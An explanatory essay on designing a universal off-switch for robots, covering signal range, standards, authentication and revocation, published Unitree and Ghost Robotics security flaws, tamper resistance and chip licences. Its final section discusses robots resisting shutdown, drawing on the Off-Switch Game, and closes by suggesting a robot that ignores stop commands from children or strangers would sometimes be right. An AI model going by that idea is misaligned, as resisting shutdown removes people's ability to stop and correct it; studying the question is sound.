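A rule such as "stop everything within 20 metres" is also harder to build than it sounds, because a signal's range depends on what is in its way. The Darmstadt switch reached about 20 metres through obstructions and over 70 metres in the open. Area grows with the square of distance, so the switch would cover at least 12 times as much ground in a park as in a cluttered building. In a block of flats, it might stop the neighbours' robots through the ceiling. To apply the rule by distance, a machine would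 have to measure how far it is from the switch, for instance by timing a radio signal there and back. Radio signals travel 3 metres in 10 nanoseconds, so a 10-nanosecond error in the round-trip time puts the distance out by 1.5 metres. That is accurate enough, but it requires an exchange of messages and better hardware than a simple receiver.

The other approach is to let the user choose which machine to stop. They could read a number off its side, but that wouldn't work in the dark or during a struggle. They could also point an infrared beam at it. García's team saw the need to point as a fault because it made the old remote unreliable. It is useful for selecting a machine because the beam reaches only what the user aims at, although someone pinned face-down couldn't aim it.

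By default, the switch should therefore stop every machine within a few metres, and the user could stop one further away by pointing at it. A few delivery robots would sometimes halt unnecessarily, but that is a small problem compared with making the visitor select the right robot while it is crushing her. Stopping machines over a wider area, as with a swarm of drones, could require a deliberate second action, such as holding the button down.

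### What a common standard would need

IEC 62745 already requires that signals affect only the intended machine. It also requires that when a lost connection returns, the machine not resume hazardous movement until someone takes a deliberate action. But the standard doesn't specify a frequency or a protocol (the format in which devices exchange messages), so two switches could both comply and still not work on each other's machines.

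The standard is also written for operators, not the public. The 2017 edition requires protection against unauthorised use, such as a key or an access code, only where the application calls for it. The draft second edition makes such protection compulsory. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026, and publication is due in 2027. The stop function of a universal switch would have to work without a key or code, since the visitor has neither. According to the draft, a wireless emergency stop should not be a machine's only one, which is a good argument for keeping the stop button on the machine itself.

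A common standard would first need a reserved radio frequency. Today's products don't share one. AutonomouStuff sells even a single stop system, the *Torc SafeStop™ Wireless Emergency Stop System*, in four bands. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth also use one of them, 2.4 GHz. Avalanche transceivers show that a shared frequency is possible, since all makes use 457 kHz. But skiers have a reason to want compatible devices, because they want to be found, while robot makers would need a law or a large customer to make them agree on a frequency.

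An organiser who controls entry can impose such an agreement. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a four-legged, two-armed robot that carried a wireless stop because the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, required all competitors to have one. Requiring a stop is very different from letting spectators press it, but the example shows that teams with very different robots can fit one when required.

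The messages themselves need strong error checks, especially if many machines are listening. For controls that transmit continuously, IEC 62745 calculates the hourly rate of undetected errors as

Λ = R × ν × b

where R is the chance that a corrupted message passes as valid, ν is the number of messages per hour and b is the number of receivers listening. Λ must stay below 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function. If that rate is one in a million hours, Λ must be below 10⁻⁸. At 72,000 messages an hour and with one machine listening, R has to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. With a thousand machines listening, it has to be a thousand times smaller. This is cheap to achieve, because each extra check bit roughly halves R, so ten more bits are enough.

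The stop circuit should work without the main computer. *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (2022) notes that the emergency stop on factory consoles uses a separate communication line from the one that moves the robot. The Darmstadt robot has a separate board that cuts power to the motors, and the buttons on the robot's arm are wired to work even if that board's processor fails. Small machines may not have room for this. The AutoRally vehicles have no true emergency stop because one would have been too large, too expensive and used too much power.

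Testing would have to cover crowds as well as single machines. The Darmstadt team reported no failures in 5,000 toggles, which is good for a cheap prototype, but the switch could still fail about once in 1,700 toggles. The test used one switch and one robot, never more than 12 metres apart. A certifier should also test a hundred machines and a thousand switches in one hall, and count both the missed stops and the false ones. Since receivers fail silently, each machine should test its own every time it starts up.

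Older machines are the hardest for the standard to cover. A cheap receiver that cuts the power would suit an old floor-cleaning robot, which is safe when it is off. Cutting the power to a drone or a humanoid would be dangerous. Their receivers need a link to the control software, which usually only the manufacturer can provide. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the choice is to ban the machine from public places or exempt it. Light, slow machines such as robot vacuum cleaners could be exempt permanently. For heavier ones, an exemption should have an end date and a visible mark, so that a bystander knows her switch won't work and she should get out of the way.

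## Can everyone hold the switch without its being forged or stolen?

The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has already sold robots that almost anyone nearby could switch off, though it probably didn't intend this. In July 2022, a video of a robot dog with a submachine gun strapped to its back alarmed people online. A hacker who posts as d0tslash soon pointed out that the dog was a Unitree, and that Unitree's dogs had a built-in radio cut-off that worked for strangers as well as owners.

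Vice's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch for Submachine Gun–Wielding Robot Dog* explains how the switch worked. Every dog had a receiver on the board that distributes power from the battery, and a particular radio signal made the board shut the robot down. Some dogs also came with a remote control that sent it. The hacker, d0tslash, copied the signal with a pocket-sized radio tool. In a video, someone presses a button on the tool and a dog seizes up and falls.

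The demonstration was small. The dog in the video ran on mains power, and d0tslash didn't try the signal on the armed one. A gun with its own battery might also keep firing after the dog under it collapsed. Still, people understandably welcomed the news. A stranger could stop a frightening machine without its owner's consent, and d0tslash published the copied signal so that others could do it without owning the remote.

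Authentication is how a machine checks whether a signal comes from someone entitled to send it. The cut-off had no authentication, so the same signal shuts down a gunman's robot dog and one searching a collapsed building for survivors. If the police send a robot dog into a house where a man is holding hostages, he can use the signal to shut it down.

Someone who copied the cut-off signal could only make the dog fall, not steer it or look through its camera. The flaws that researchers found in Unitree's robots over the next few years would have let an attacker do much more.

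### One key for many robots

In spring 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained a remote-access service that the company had not told customers about. The service started whenever the dog found an internet connection. One key gave access to every dog on the service, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Anyone with the key could watch through the dogs' cameras and take full control of any dog that still had its default password. 1,919 devices had connected at some point, but only two were still active at the time of the report.

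Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside company's service. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that Unitree shut the service down and said its newer models were unaffected. Makris couldn't tell whether Unitree had created a backdoor deliberately or through carelessness. NIST's *CVE-2025-2894 Detail*, an entry in the US government's public list of software flaws, describes a flaw that lets the manufacturer and anyone else with the right key take complete remote control of the robot.

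The newer models had a different flaw. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre showed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take over two of Unitree's robot dogs and two of its humanoids. The robots encrypted their Wi-Fi set-up messages, but Unitree had built the same keys into all of them, and Makris had already published those keys in July. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes him as saying that a simple attack "might be just to reboot the robot", which amounts to a forged stop. The same access also let an attacker install software, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

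The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and say it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris also worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing one of the affected models and had not answered his warning.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a second key, which protects configuration files, was the same in every G1 humanoid they checked, so anyone who extracted it from one robot had it for all of them. They still call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison with the rest of the industry is hard to rely on, because in it they say the G1 has no built-in secrets, which contradicts their own findings. If the comparison is even roughly right, many other robots are easier to break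 into.

Similar problems continued into 2026. In February, NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded that attackers could obtain the key material protecting software updates for what appeared to be all of Unitree's current products, although nobody had publicly shown how to insert an altered update without the owner's knowledge. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey from the same month, concludes that Unitree had not consistently carried security improvements from one generation to the next.

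### When the issuer hands out the keys

By 2026, Unitree was protecting the G1's Bluetooth link with a different key for each robot, rather than one shared by all units. A nearby device could get the robot's key in encrypted form, but only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. The researcher Olivier Laflamme found that the service would do this for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot, so an attacker could still obtain the right key.

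The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the missing check in July. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) adds that the company paid Laflamme a bounty and that he found its cooperation close to ideal, a marked change from the year before. Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

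The same article covers a flaw in the Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. Anyone who joined the robot's internal Wi-Fi could send it an emergency stop without logging in, which is roughly what a universal off-switch would allow. But they could also steer it and watch its camera feeds. Spain's cyber security agency listed no fix.

A stop receiver should therefore be able only to stop the machine. It should not share a connection with steering, cameras or software updates, and the wire from it to the motor controller should carry only the stop request. If someone breaks the authentication on such a receiver, the worst they can do is halt the machine, as in 2022. But if the receiver shares its key with the steering, anyone who steals that key can also steer the machine.

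There are three main ways to decide whose stop signals a machine should obey. It can obey everyone, anyone whose switch holds a key common to all switches, or anyone with a personal credential that nobody has cancelled.

### No authentication

In the simplest design, a machine obeys any correctly formed request, so the system needs no secret that could be stolen and no authority to manage it. Anyone can use the switch, including a child, a tourist or someone who borrowed it a minute ago. Nobody can meaningfully forge a switch, because a home-made one is as valid as a bought one.

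The drawback is that a machine can't keep a prankster out or record who stopped it. But a universal off-switch would have this drawback anyway if it also worked by voice or by a button on the machine, because a spoken "stop" carries no credential. Someone who wants to freeze a delivery robot could just shout at it. Authenticating the radio signal helps only against attacks that can't be carried out by shouting.

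A prankster who shouts a stop command has to be in the street, where people can see him, and affects only the machines within earshot. With a radio, he can sit in a flat and use a much stronger transmitter than an ordinary switch has. In open air, a radio signal's range grows with the square root of its power, so 100 times the power gives 10 times the range and 100 times the area. A signal that normally reaches 70 metres would then reach 700 metres and cover about 1.5 square kilometres. If that area held 50 delivery robots, one person could halt them all.

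A machine can block distant attackers without relying on a secret by timing a radio signal to the switch and back, and ignoring switches that are too far away. If the signal contains a random number, a distant transmitter can't fake a quick reply, because nobody can send the number back before receiving it. An attacker trying to stop 50 robots spread across a district would need a transmitter close to each one, which is possible but much harder.

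### A shared key

In a shared-key system, every switch and every machine holds the same secret key. The switch uses the key to compute a short check value from each message, and the machine repeats the calculation. If the two values match, the machine stops. Each message should also include the time, so that the machine can reject a valid message that an attacker recorded and played back the next day.

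A shared key would be a weak defence even if nobody ever extracted it. It separates people who have a switch from people who don't, but everyone is supposed to have one. The teenager who wants the parcel can use his own switch. The key would stop only people who build their own transmitters, who are also the most likely to know how to extract it.

The key would not stay secret for long either. Suppose there are N switches, and each has a small chance p of giving up its key over some period. If the leaks are independent, the chance that no switch leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

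1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in 100 million and everyone on Earth has a switch, so N is 8 billion. The expected number of leaks is N × p, or 80, and the chance of having none is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. A country of 69 million people would still have about a 50% chance of at least one leak. To keep the chance of any leak worldwide below 1%, p would have to be less than about one in 800 billion.

One in 100 million is only an illustration, and probably an optimistic one. Unitree's common keys became public with far fewer than 8 billion robots in circulation. Leaks are also not independent, since someone who learns to open one cheap model can open every switch of that model. Such clustering could in principle make a period with no leaks more likely, but it doesn't help much in practice because attackers can buy whichever switch is easiest to open, work on it for as long as they like, and need to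 succeed only once.

Designers could keep the secret key out of the machines by using digital signatures. The switch would sign a message with the secret key, and the machine would check the signature with a second key that anyone may know. Taking a robot apart would then reveal nothing useful to a forger, but all 8 billion switches would still hold the same secret key.

Replacing the key after a leak would be slow. Manufacturers would have to update every switch and machine. Until they finished, machines would also have to accept the old key, or people whose switches hadn't been updated couldn't stop them. Many machines might never get the update. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of 255 robot flaws in a public security database had confirmed evidence of a fix. The shared key is therefore the worst of the three designs, because it combines the main weakness of an open switch with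 the upkeep of a closed one.

### Personal credentials and revocation

With personal credentials, each switch has its own secret signing key and a certificate, a short file in which an authority vouches for that key. When the visitor in the kitchen presses her switch, it sends the stop request, the time, her certificate and her signature. The robot checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate and that the signature is hers. It then checks that the message is only a few seconds old and that nobody has cancelled her switch.

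With a common modern signature scheme, the whole message is about 180 bytes. It takes about 30 milliseconds to send at 50,000 bits a second, a modest speed for short-range radio. The machine needs an internet connection only for the last check.

Personal credentials have two advantages over the other designs. First, they leave a record of who stopped which machine. If a robot doing chest compressions halts and the patient dies, investigators can find out whose switch sent the signal. Second, they allow revocation, which means cancelling one person's switch so that machines no longer obey it. If the teenager freezes a delivery robot every Friday, a court could have his switch cancelled without affecting anyone else's. But revocation can't prevent the first misuse of a valid switch or stop him from borrowing his sister's.

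A flaw in Shark's robot vacuum cleaners shows the limits of giving each device its own credential. Each vacuum had its own certificate, but the certificates' permissions were too broad, so a researcher who extracted one could send commands to another Shark vacuum. Shark fixed the problem in July 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A universal off-switch would need broad permissions, because every switch must work on every machine. A stolen switch could therefore stop any machine until the switch's owner reported the theft and the report reached that machine.

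Telling machines which switches have been cancelled is the hardest technical problem with this design. Suppose people lose 1% of 8 billion switches each year and certificates last a year. Machines would need a list of up to 80 million cancelled switches, which comes to 640 megabytes at 8 bytes each. If certificates lasted only a week, the list would cover only a week's losses, or about 12 megabytes, and a delivery robot could download it every night at its depot. But every switch would then need a new certificate every week. A switch left in a drawer for a month would not work, and neither would the switch of a woman whose violent partner keeps her offline.

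Designers also have to decide what a machine should do when its list of revoked switches is out of date, for example in a basement with no signal. If it doesn't stop, a missed download may get someone in danger hurt, but if it does, a thief may cause a false stop. For most machines, the false stop does much less harm, so a machine should stop when in doubt. Revocation would then work well against someone who pesters delivery robots in a city, but hardly at all in places without coverage.

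The record also creates risks. If the visitor stops the robot and its owner can read her name in the log, he knows whom to blame. A log of every press also shows where people were and when. The switch should therefore transmit nothing until someone presses it, and it could carry a batch of single-use certificates that only the issuer can link to a name. The owner would see that someone had stopped the robot, and a court could ask the issuer who it was. This protects people from the owner but not from the issuer, so who controls the issuer matters a great deal.

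The strongest argument against making machines obey only personal credentials is that some people would have no valid switch, yet a robot can injure them as badly as anyone else. They include young children, visitors from countries whose certificates the machine doesn't recognise, migrants who avoid registering with any authority, and anyone whose switch has just been stolen.

A robot sold today may still be in use in 15 years, and by then somebody may be able to forge the signatures on new stop messages. An attacker could not reuse old recordings of stop messages because the times in them would have passed. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies to strengthen their encryption because of advances in AI and quantum computing, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Three US government bodies, including the NSA, added that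 the AI advances pose no immediate, widespread threat. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are much longer. With ML-DSA, a US government standard, the 180-byte message would grow to about 6,000 bytes and take about a second to send at the same speed.

### The argument from encrypted data

A similar dispute has run for decades over whether the police should have guaranteed access to encrypted data. In the 1990s, law enforcement organisations lobbied to require data and communication services to build in such access, but the attempt eventually failed. When the idea returned, Abelson, Anderson, Schneier and 12 colleagues argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). The title compares such access to a key left under a doormat for the police, which a burglar could also use. They warned that it would introduce security flaws that are hard to foresee and detect. They also asked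 who would govern a worldwide system and make it respect human rights and the rule of law.

Much of this applies to a universal off-switch. A police-access scheme might give keys to a fairly small number of officials, probably with training and supervision. If even they can't be relied on to keep a key safe, 8 billion people can't be expected to. The warning about hidden flaws also applies, because a compulsory receiver would add a way into every machine, and a fault in a widely used design would affect many manufacturers at once. Unitree's 2025 flaw was in a convenience feature for setting up Wi-Fi, where most buyers wouldn't expect to find a way to take over the whole robot. Governance would be difficult too, since countries would have to agree whose certificates to accept.

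But a false stop does a different kind of harm from a stolen decryption key. Someone who steals a decryption key may be able to read years of stored messages, and the people who wrote them may never find out. Changing the key doesn't make those messages secret again. A false stop reveals nothing private. It affects a machine in one place, people nearby can usually see that it has happened, and it ends when someone resets the machine.

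Advocates of the switch shouldn't overstate this. Unlike a stolen message, a halted drone might fall on someone. A false stop is a minor harm only if the machine has a good safe state and the attacker can't halt thousands at once. If someone stopped every driverless car in a city during rush hour, ambulances could not get through, and people would die before the cars were reset.

The argument about secrecy also depends on there being a secret to protect. Police access to encrypted messages requires one, because encryption would be pointless if anyone could decrypt the messages. An off-switch can work without a secret, just as an escalator is still useful when any passenger can stop it. The objections to police access therefore apply very strongly to a shared key, fairly strongly to a single worldwide issuer of credentials, and much less to an open switch, as long as the receiver can only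 stop the machine.

### Open up close, signed at a distance

The best compromise is probably to require a credential only when someone is far from the machine or wants to stop several at once. Within about 5 metres, a machine should stop for anyone who presses its button, shouts or uses a switch with no certificate. At that distance, a prankster with a switch can do little that he couldn't do by shouting, and a person in danger may have no time to prove who she is.

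The machine should require a valid signature for a stop command sent from further away. A neighbour across the street could still stop a robot that is attacking someone in a front garden, but the machine would record her certificate. Halting a whole group of machines should also require a signature, perhaps from two people, because a single false stop could do much more harm.

The machine would have to judge distance by timing replies rather than by signal strength, because otherwise an attacker with a powerful transmitter could appear to be close by. A cheap robot vacuum could reasonably omit the long-range function to save money.

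Theft would also matter less. Someone who stole the visitor's switch would gain only the power to stop machines from a distance, and would lose that power over each machine once it received notice that the switch had been cancelled. Meanwhile, the visitor could still stop the robot in the kitchen by shouting at it.

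## Would a dangerous owner, or the machine itself, defeat the switch?

A shouted command can stop a robot only if its owner has left the microphone connected. An owner who plans to hurt someone with the robot has the most reason to disconnect it, while those who leave it connected are mostly people who would never have misused their robots. This selection problem is the main reason to doubt that a universal off-switch could deal with misuse.

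Suppose a town has 1,000 ordinary machines and 10 whose owners misuse them. A working switch remains on 950 of the ordinary machines but only 2 of the misused ones. The switch then reaches 952 of the 1,010 machines, or 94%. That figure would look excellent in a government report, even though the switch reaches only 2 of the 10 dangerous machines.

The overall figure is also a poor guide to improvement. If inspectors persuade another 40 ordinary owners to repair their switches, coverage rises from 94% to 98%, but nobody is safer from misuse. Coverage barely changes if tougher parts keep the switch working in 5 of the misused machines, even though it then works in more than twice as many dangerous machines as before. A regulator should therefore measure how often the switch still worked in machines that people had used to hurt someone.

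Almost all false stops affect ordinary owners, because they own nearly all the machines that a prankster's switch can stop. If pranks become common, some of these owners will disconnect their switches too, which will weaken protection against accidents.

### What the switch would still achieve

The selection problem hardly affects malfunctions. If 1% of the town's ordinary machines, or 10 machines, malfunction dangerously in a year, the switch works on 9 or 10 of them.

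It also matters less for misuse on impulse, because removing a switch takes foresight. A man who orders his robot to hit his brother during an argument has probably not removed its switch beforehand. Suppose 5 of the 10 misusers act on impulse and keep a working switch as often as ordinary owners do (95%), while only 20% of the planners keep one. The switch then works on between 5 and 6 of the 10 machines (5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.2). Nobody knows what the real split would be, since few homes have a robot strong enough to hurt anyone.

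The switch is even more likely to work on machines that are stolen, hired or hacked. A thief who grabs a delivery robot and drives it at people has had little time to disable the switch. Someone who hires a robot for the weekend has to return it to a company that can check the switch. A hacker in another country can change a robot's software but can't cut a wire inside it, so they can't disable a switch that has its own circuit.

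### Making the switch harder to remove

Designers could start with parts that resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews ways to control the chips that run AI systems, and sorts possible tamperers into companies, well-funded groups and governments. It concludes that the hardware need not be perfectly tamper-proof. The hardware should make cheating cost companies and private groups more than complying, and if a government tampers with it, it should leave evidence that an inspector can find.

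The first standard would work well on an owner who is just tired of false stops, because an afternoon's work and a lost warranty would put most such people off. It would work badly on an attacker, who would have to give up the attack to comply. Evidence of tampering would help a court or a repair shop, but it would not protect the visitor if nobody inspects the robot until after she is hurt.

A robot could instead disable itself when someone opens the case. Ansari describes a chip design that blows microscopic fuses if its sensors detect an intrusion. In a household robot, this could disable the machine when someone only wanted to replace a worn gear, so the sensors should cover only the stop receiver and the motor controller. The owner could still block the stop signal without opening the case by wrapping the antenna in foil.

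Under the internal run permission, the motors turn only while the stop receiver confirms that it works, so unplugging the receiver would stop the machine. An owner could try to fake the confirmation with a wire or a copied signal. To make that harder, the motor controller can send the receiver a fresh random number, which the receiver returns with a signature that only it can produce. The owner would then have to extract the receiver's key or replace the motor controller, which takes skill.

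The receiver should also check that signals can reach it. Foil close to an antenna changes how much of a test signal reflects back, and a robot can play a short tone to check that its microphone picks it up. These tests would have to tolerate rain, dirt and a noisy kitchen. If they were too strict, robots would keep halting for no reason, and owners would look for ways to bypass the tests.

Like tamper-resistant parts, fines for removing the switch would deter people who remove it for convenience but do little to stop someone planning an assault, who already risks prison. Penalizing people who sell bypass kits or disconnect switches for money would do more, because many would-be attackers couldn't disable the switch without help.

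### Licences built into chips

An owner can tape over a microphone much more easily than rewire a computer chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the off-switch inside the chip. The design is for the powerful chips in AI data centres, to make them useless if stolen or smuggled.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block performs a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and holds an allowance that falls by one with each operation. To top up the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it out. An authority that approves of the chip's use signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and raises the allowance. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

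An old licence is useless because it was issued for an old random number. The chip stores only the public half of the key, so an attacker has no secret to extract from it. Petrie chose run permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A hostile owner could keep a robot in the same conditions.

The large number of blocks is the main defence. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits packed beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

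Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect a block against people who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. The review classes such off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate that on-chip controls that meter a chip's use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

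The idea of renewable licences predates Petrie's proposal. In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, described chips that would drop to 1% of their performance when a licence ran out. Ansari notes that these resemble an Intel product that unlocks features for a fee.

A robot would need a different kind of shutdown from either design. A chip that fails in a data centre spoils a calculation, but a humanoid whose chip fails mid-step falls over. Slowing its computer to 1% would probably have the same result. The robot would have to reach a safe state before its allowance ran out.

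Robots may also stay in use longer than data-centre chips, which weakens one of Petrie's back-up designs. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in case one has a hidden flaw. One kind uses no cryptography and instead holds 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. Each random number picks out 50 of them, and a valid licence must give their values. After 100 licences, which Petrie expects to take about five years, an owner who has recorded them all might know half the bits. To forge a licence, he would have to guess the other 25 or so, which takes about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one per second. After 15 years of monthly licences, he might know as many as 9,000 bits and have only about 5 to guess, which takes about 32 attempts.

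More basically, the authority can't refuse a licence for a dangerous machine unless it knows the machine is dangerous, and nobody outside the kitchen knows. Licences would be more useful as a check on the off-switch. The authority could renew a robot's licence only if its stop receiver had passed a test since the last renewal. An owner who disconnected the receiver could then use the robot only until its licence expired. This would limit someone who keeps a doctored robot for months, but it would not stop someone who disconnects the receiver on the morning of the attack.

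Short licences close that gap but make outages more harmful. Petrie recommends licences lasting days, to leave time to restore a broken connection. The signing keys would also need protection, because a thief could use them to license every chip, and if someone destroyed all copies, every chip would stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping several back-ups and requiring a number of independent parties to sign together.

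### Weapons that expire

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, argued for expiring licences on weapons in a 2014 Scientific American article. That summer, the insurgent group ISIS had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS paraded the equipment and then used it to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and the United States ended up bombing equipment it had supplied.

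Zittrain proposed that tanks and missiles should stop working after a set date unless they received a coded renewal from a satellite. Renewal would be routine unless someone had stolen the weapon. He pointed to existing technology, including the devices that keep American nuclear weapons unusable without the right codes.

This case is much easier than the kitchen because the Iraqi army had every reason to leave the switch in place, and ISIS could start removing it only after the capture. Mosul fell in June 2014 and the dam in August, so equipment on a monthly renewal would have expired in between unless ISIS had already bypassed the expiry.

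He considered giving the switch to the army that bought the weapons or to the government that supplied them, though the second option would make the sale more like a rental. He also considered giving it to the United Nations Security Council, which could trigger it only by a vote. He expected vetoes to block most attempts, but thought the council might agree in cases like al-Qaeda, against which it already had an arms embargo.

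Zittrain acknowledged that a switch might not work when someone needed it, or that an enemy might hack it and disable an army in the field. Tanks start without a key because keys are easy to lose on a battlefield, and a licence that doesn't arrive would cause the same problem as a lost key. He also warned that governments might export more weapons if they believed they could switch them off later. If the switches then proved easy to bypass, the world would be worse off.

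That last warning applies to household robots too. A parliament that trusted the off-switch might allow stronger and faster robots into homes. If an owner then removed the switch, a visitor would face a more powerful machine. The law should limit robots' strength and speed on the assumption that the switch may be missing.

Remote control over exported hardware is also politically difficult. Ansari describes this problem for chips: importing countries are unlikely to accept a device that lets a foreign government turn their chips off. Requiring several governments to agree to a shutdown would reduce this objection, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would operate.

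### What happened to stolen phones

Advocates of kill switches often point to smartphones, which their owners can lock remotely after a theft. Minnesota was the first US state to require such a feature, and California the first to require that it be on by default.

In February 2015, officials from San Francisco, New York and London credited the locks with a large fall in theft. Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015) reports that in the year after Apple introduced its lock in September 2013, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, and smartphone thefts in London halved. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* gives the same percentages for the American cities but over January 2013 to December 2014, and CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* puts London's fall at only 40% in a year.

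California's law can't have caused any of this directly, because it took effect in July 2015, months after the announcement. Default locking can't explain much of it either. Apple's lock was optional until September 2014, according to the payments news site PYMNTS, so for most of the period it protected only people who had turned it on.

Crime was also falling in general. CIO reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% between 2013 and 2014, and that those involving smartphones fell only slightly more, by 27%. iPhone thefts fell by 40%, which left about 23% fewer than if they had followed the general trend.

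The comparison between phone makes in London is more persuasive. Within months of Apple's first lock, iPhone thefts there fell by 24% while Samsung thefts rose by 3%, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide*. A general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation, because both makes were on the same streets with the same police. Some of the difference may come from thieves taking Samsungs instead, which doesn't reduce the total number of thefts. The Behavioural Insights Team and the UK Home Office analysed every phone theft the Metropolitan Police recorded between August 2012 and January 2014, and also found that manufacturers' security features reduced theft.

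The effect did not last everywhere. About a decade after Apple's lock appeared, the UK government's *Crackdown to halt rise in phone thefts* reported that snatch thefts had risen by more than 150% in a year, with an estimated 78,000 people losing phones or bags. According to GMX, thieves had found illicit software that reset locked phones and could sell them abroad. A phone-security vendor quoted by BusinessCloud argues that locks deterred casual thieves but led organised gangs to pay for technical experts. Apple told Parliament that it had extended its lock to spare parts in 2024, which makes a locked phone worth less when thieves break it up.

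Apple then turned on stronger protection by default. In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported a claim by the head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, that the share of phones stolen in London that were later reactivated had fallen from about 80% to 20% or less. The force's own statement, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, is more cautious and mentions only "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample that had not been reactivated. Carey (2026), in *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’*, reports that phone thefts in London fell by 18% in the year to May 2026, but that the police had also been running a two-year crackdown. Nobody has separated the effect of the crackdown from that of Apple's change.

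The phone locks probably did reduce theft, but they are weak evidence that an off-switch would stop a determined attacker. A phone's owner wants to keep the lock, and a thief wants money. A lock that fails 20% of the time may still be worth having, because a gang that can resell only one stolen phone in five loses most of its income. But a robot owner who wants to hurt a visitor needs only one robot without a working switch.

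Experience with phones supports requiring the switch on every make of robot. The Metropolitan Police has asked for a law covering all phone manufacturers because it expects thieves to move to whichever phones are easiest to resell. Someone planning to misuse a robot would likewise buy the model whose switch is easiest to remove.

### Machines built at home

A dangerous owner could also build his own machine. A hobbyist can put together a drone or a wheeled robot from motors, a battery and a cheap control board, so there is no manufacturer who could be required to fit a switch.

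Lawmakers could extend the rule to parts, for example by requiring that powerful motor controllers not run without a stop receiver. But motor controllers are fairly simple to make, and similar ones drive electric bicycles and washing machines. Advanced chips are easier to control because very few companies can manufacture them. Ansari warns that this advantage may not last. A small robot also doesn't need an advanced chip.

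*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses an off-switch for AI development as a whole, and lists as an open question how widely AI could spread before such a switch became infeasible. For robots, the answer depends on the kind of machine. Few people could build a humanoid strong enough to pin an adult to a wall, so a rule on manufacturers would cover most of those for now. But a universal off-switch would do very little against home-built drones, and many people could build a drone that injures someone.

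### When the machine resists the stop

A robot might also prevent people from switching it off even if its owner never ordered it to. It wouldn't have to fear death to do this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. Any machine that plans ahead to complete a task may treat its off-switch as an obstacle.

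*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would not disable its off-switch. In the model, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and give the person a chance to press the switch.

Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, a person who judges correctly allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone and waits than if it acts at once.

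The gain shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 90% sure of its plan, e would have to be below 0.1. In this simple version, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The paper's model is a little more favourable to people, because it assumes that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

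This result is awkward for a universal off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch. But a universal switch is also for children, and for strangers who don't know what the robot is doing. A robot that reasoned this way might ignore those people, and would sometimes be right to do so.

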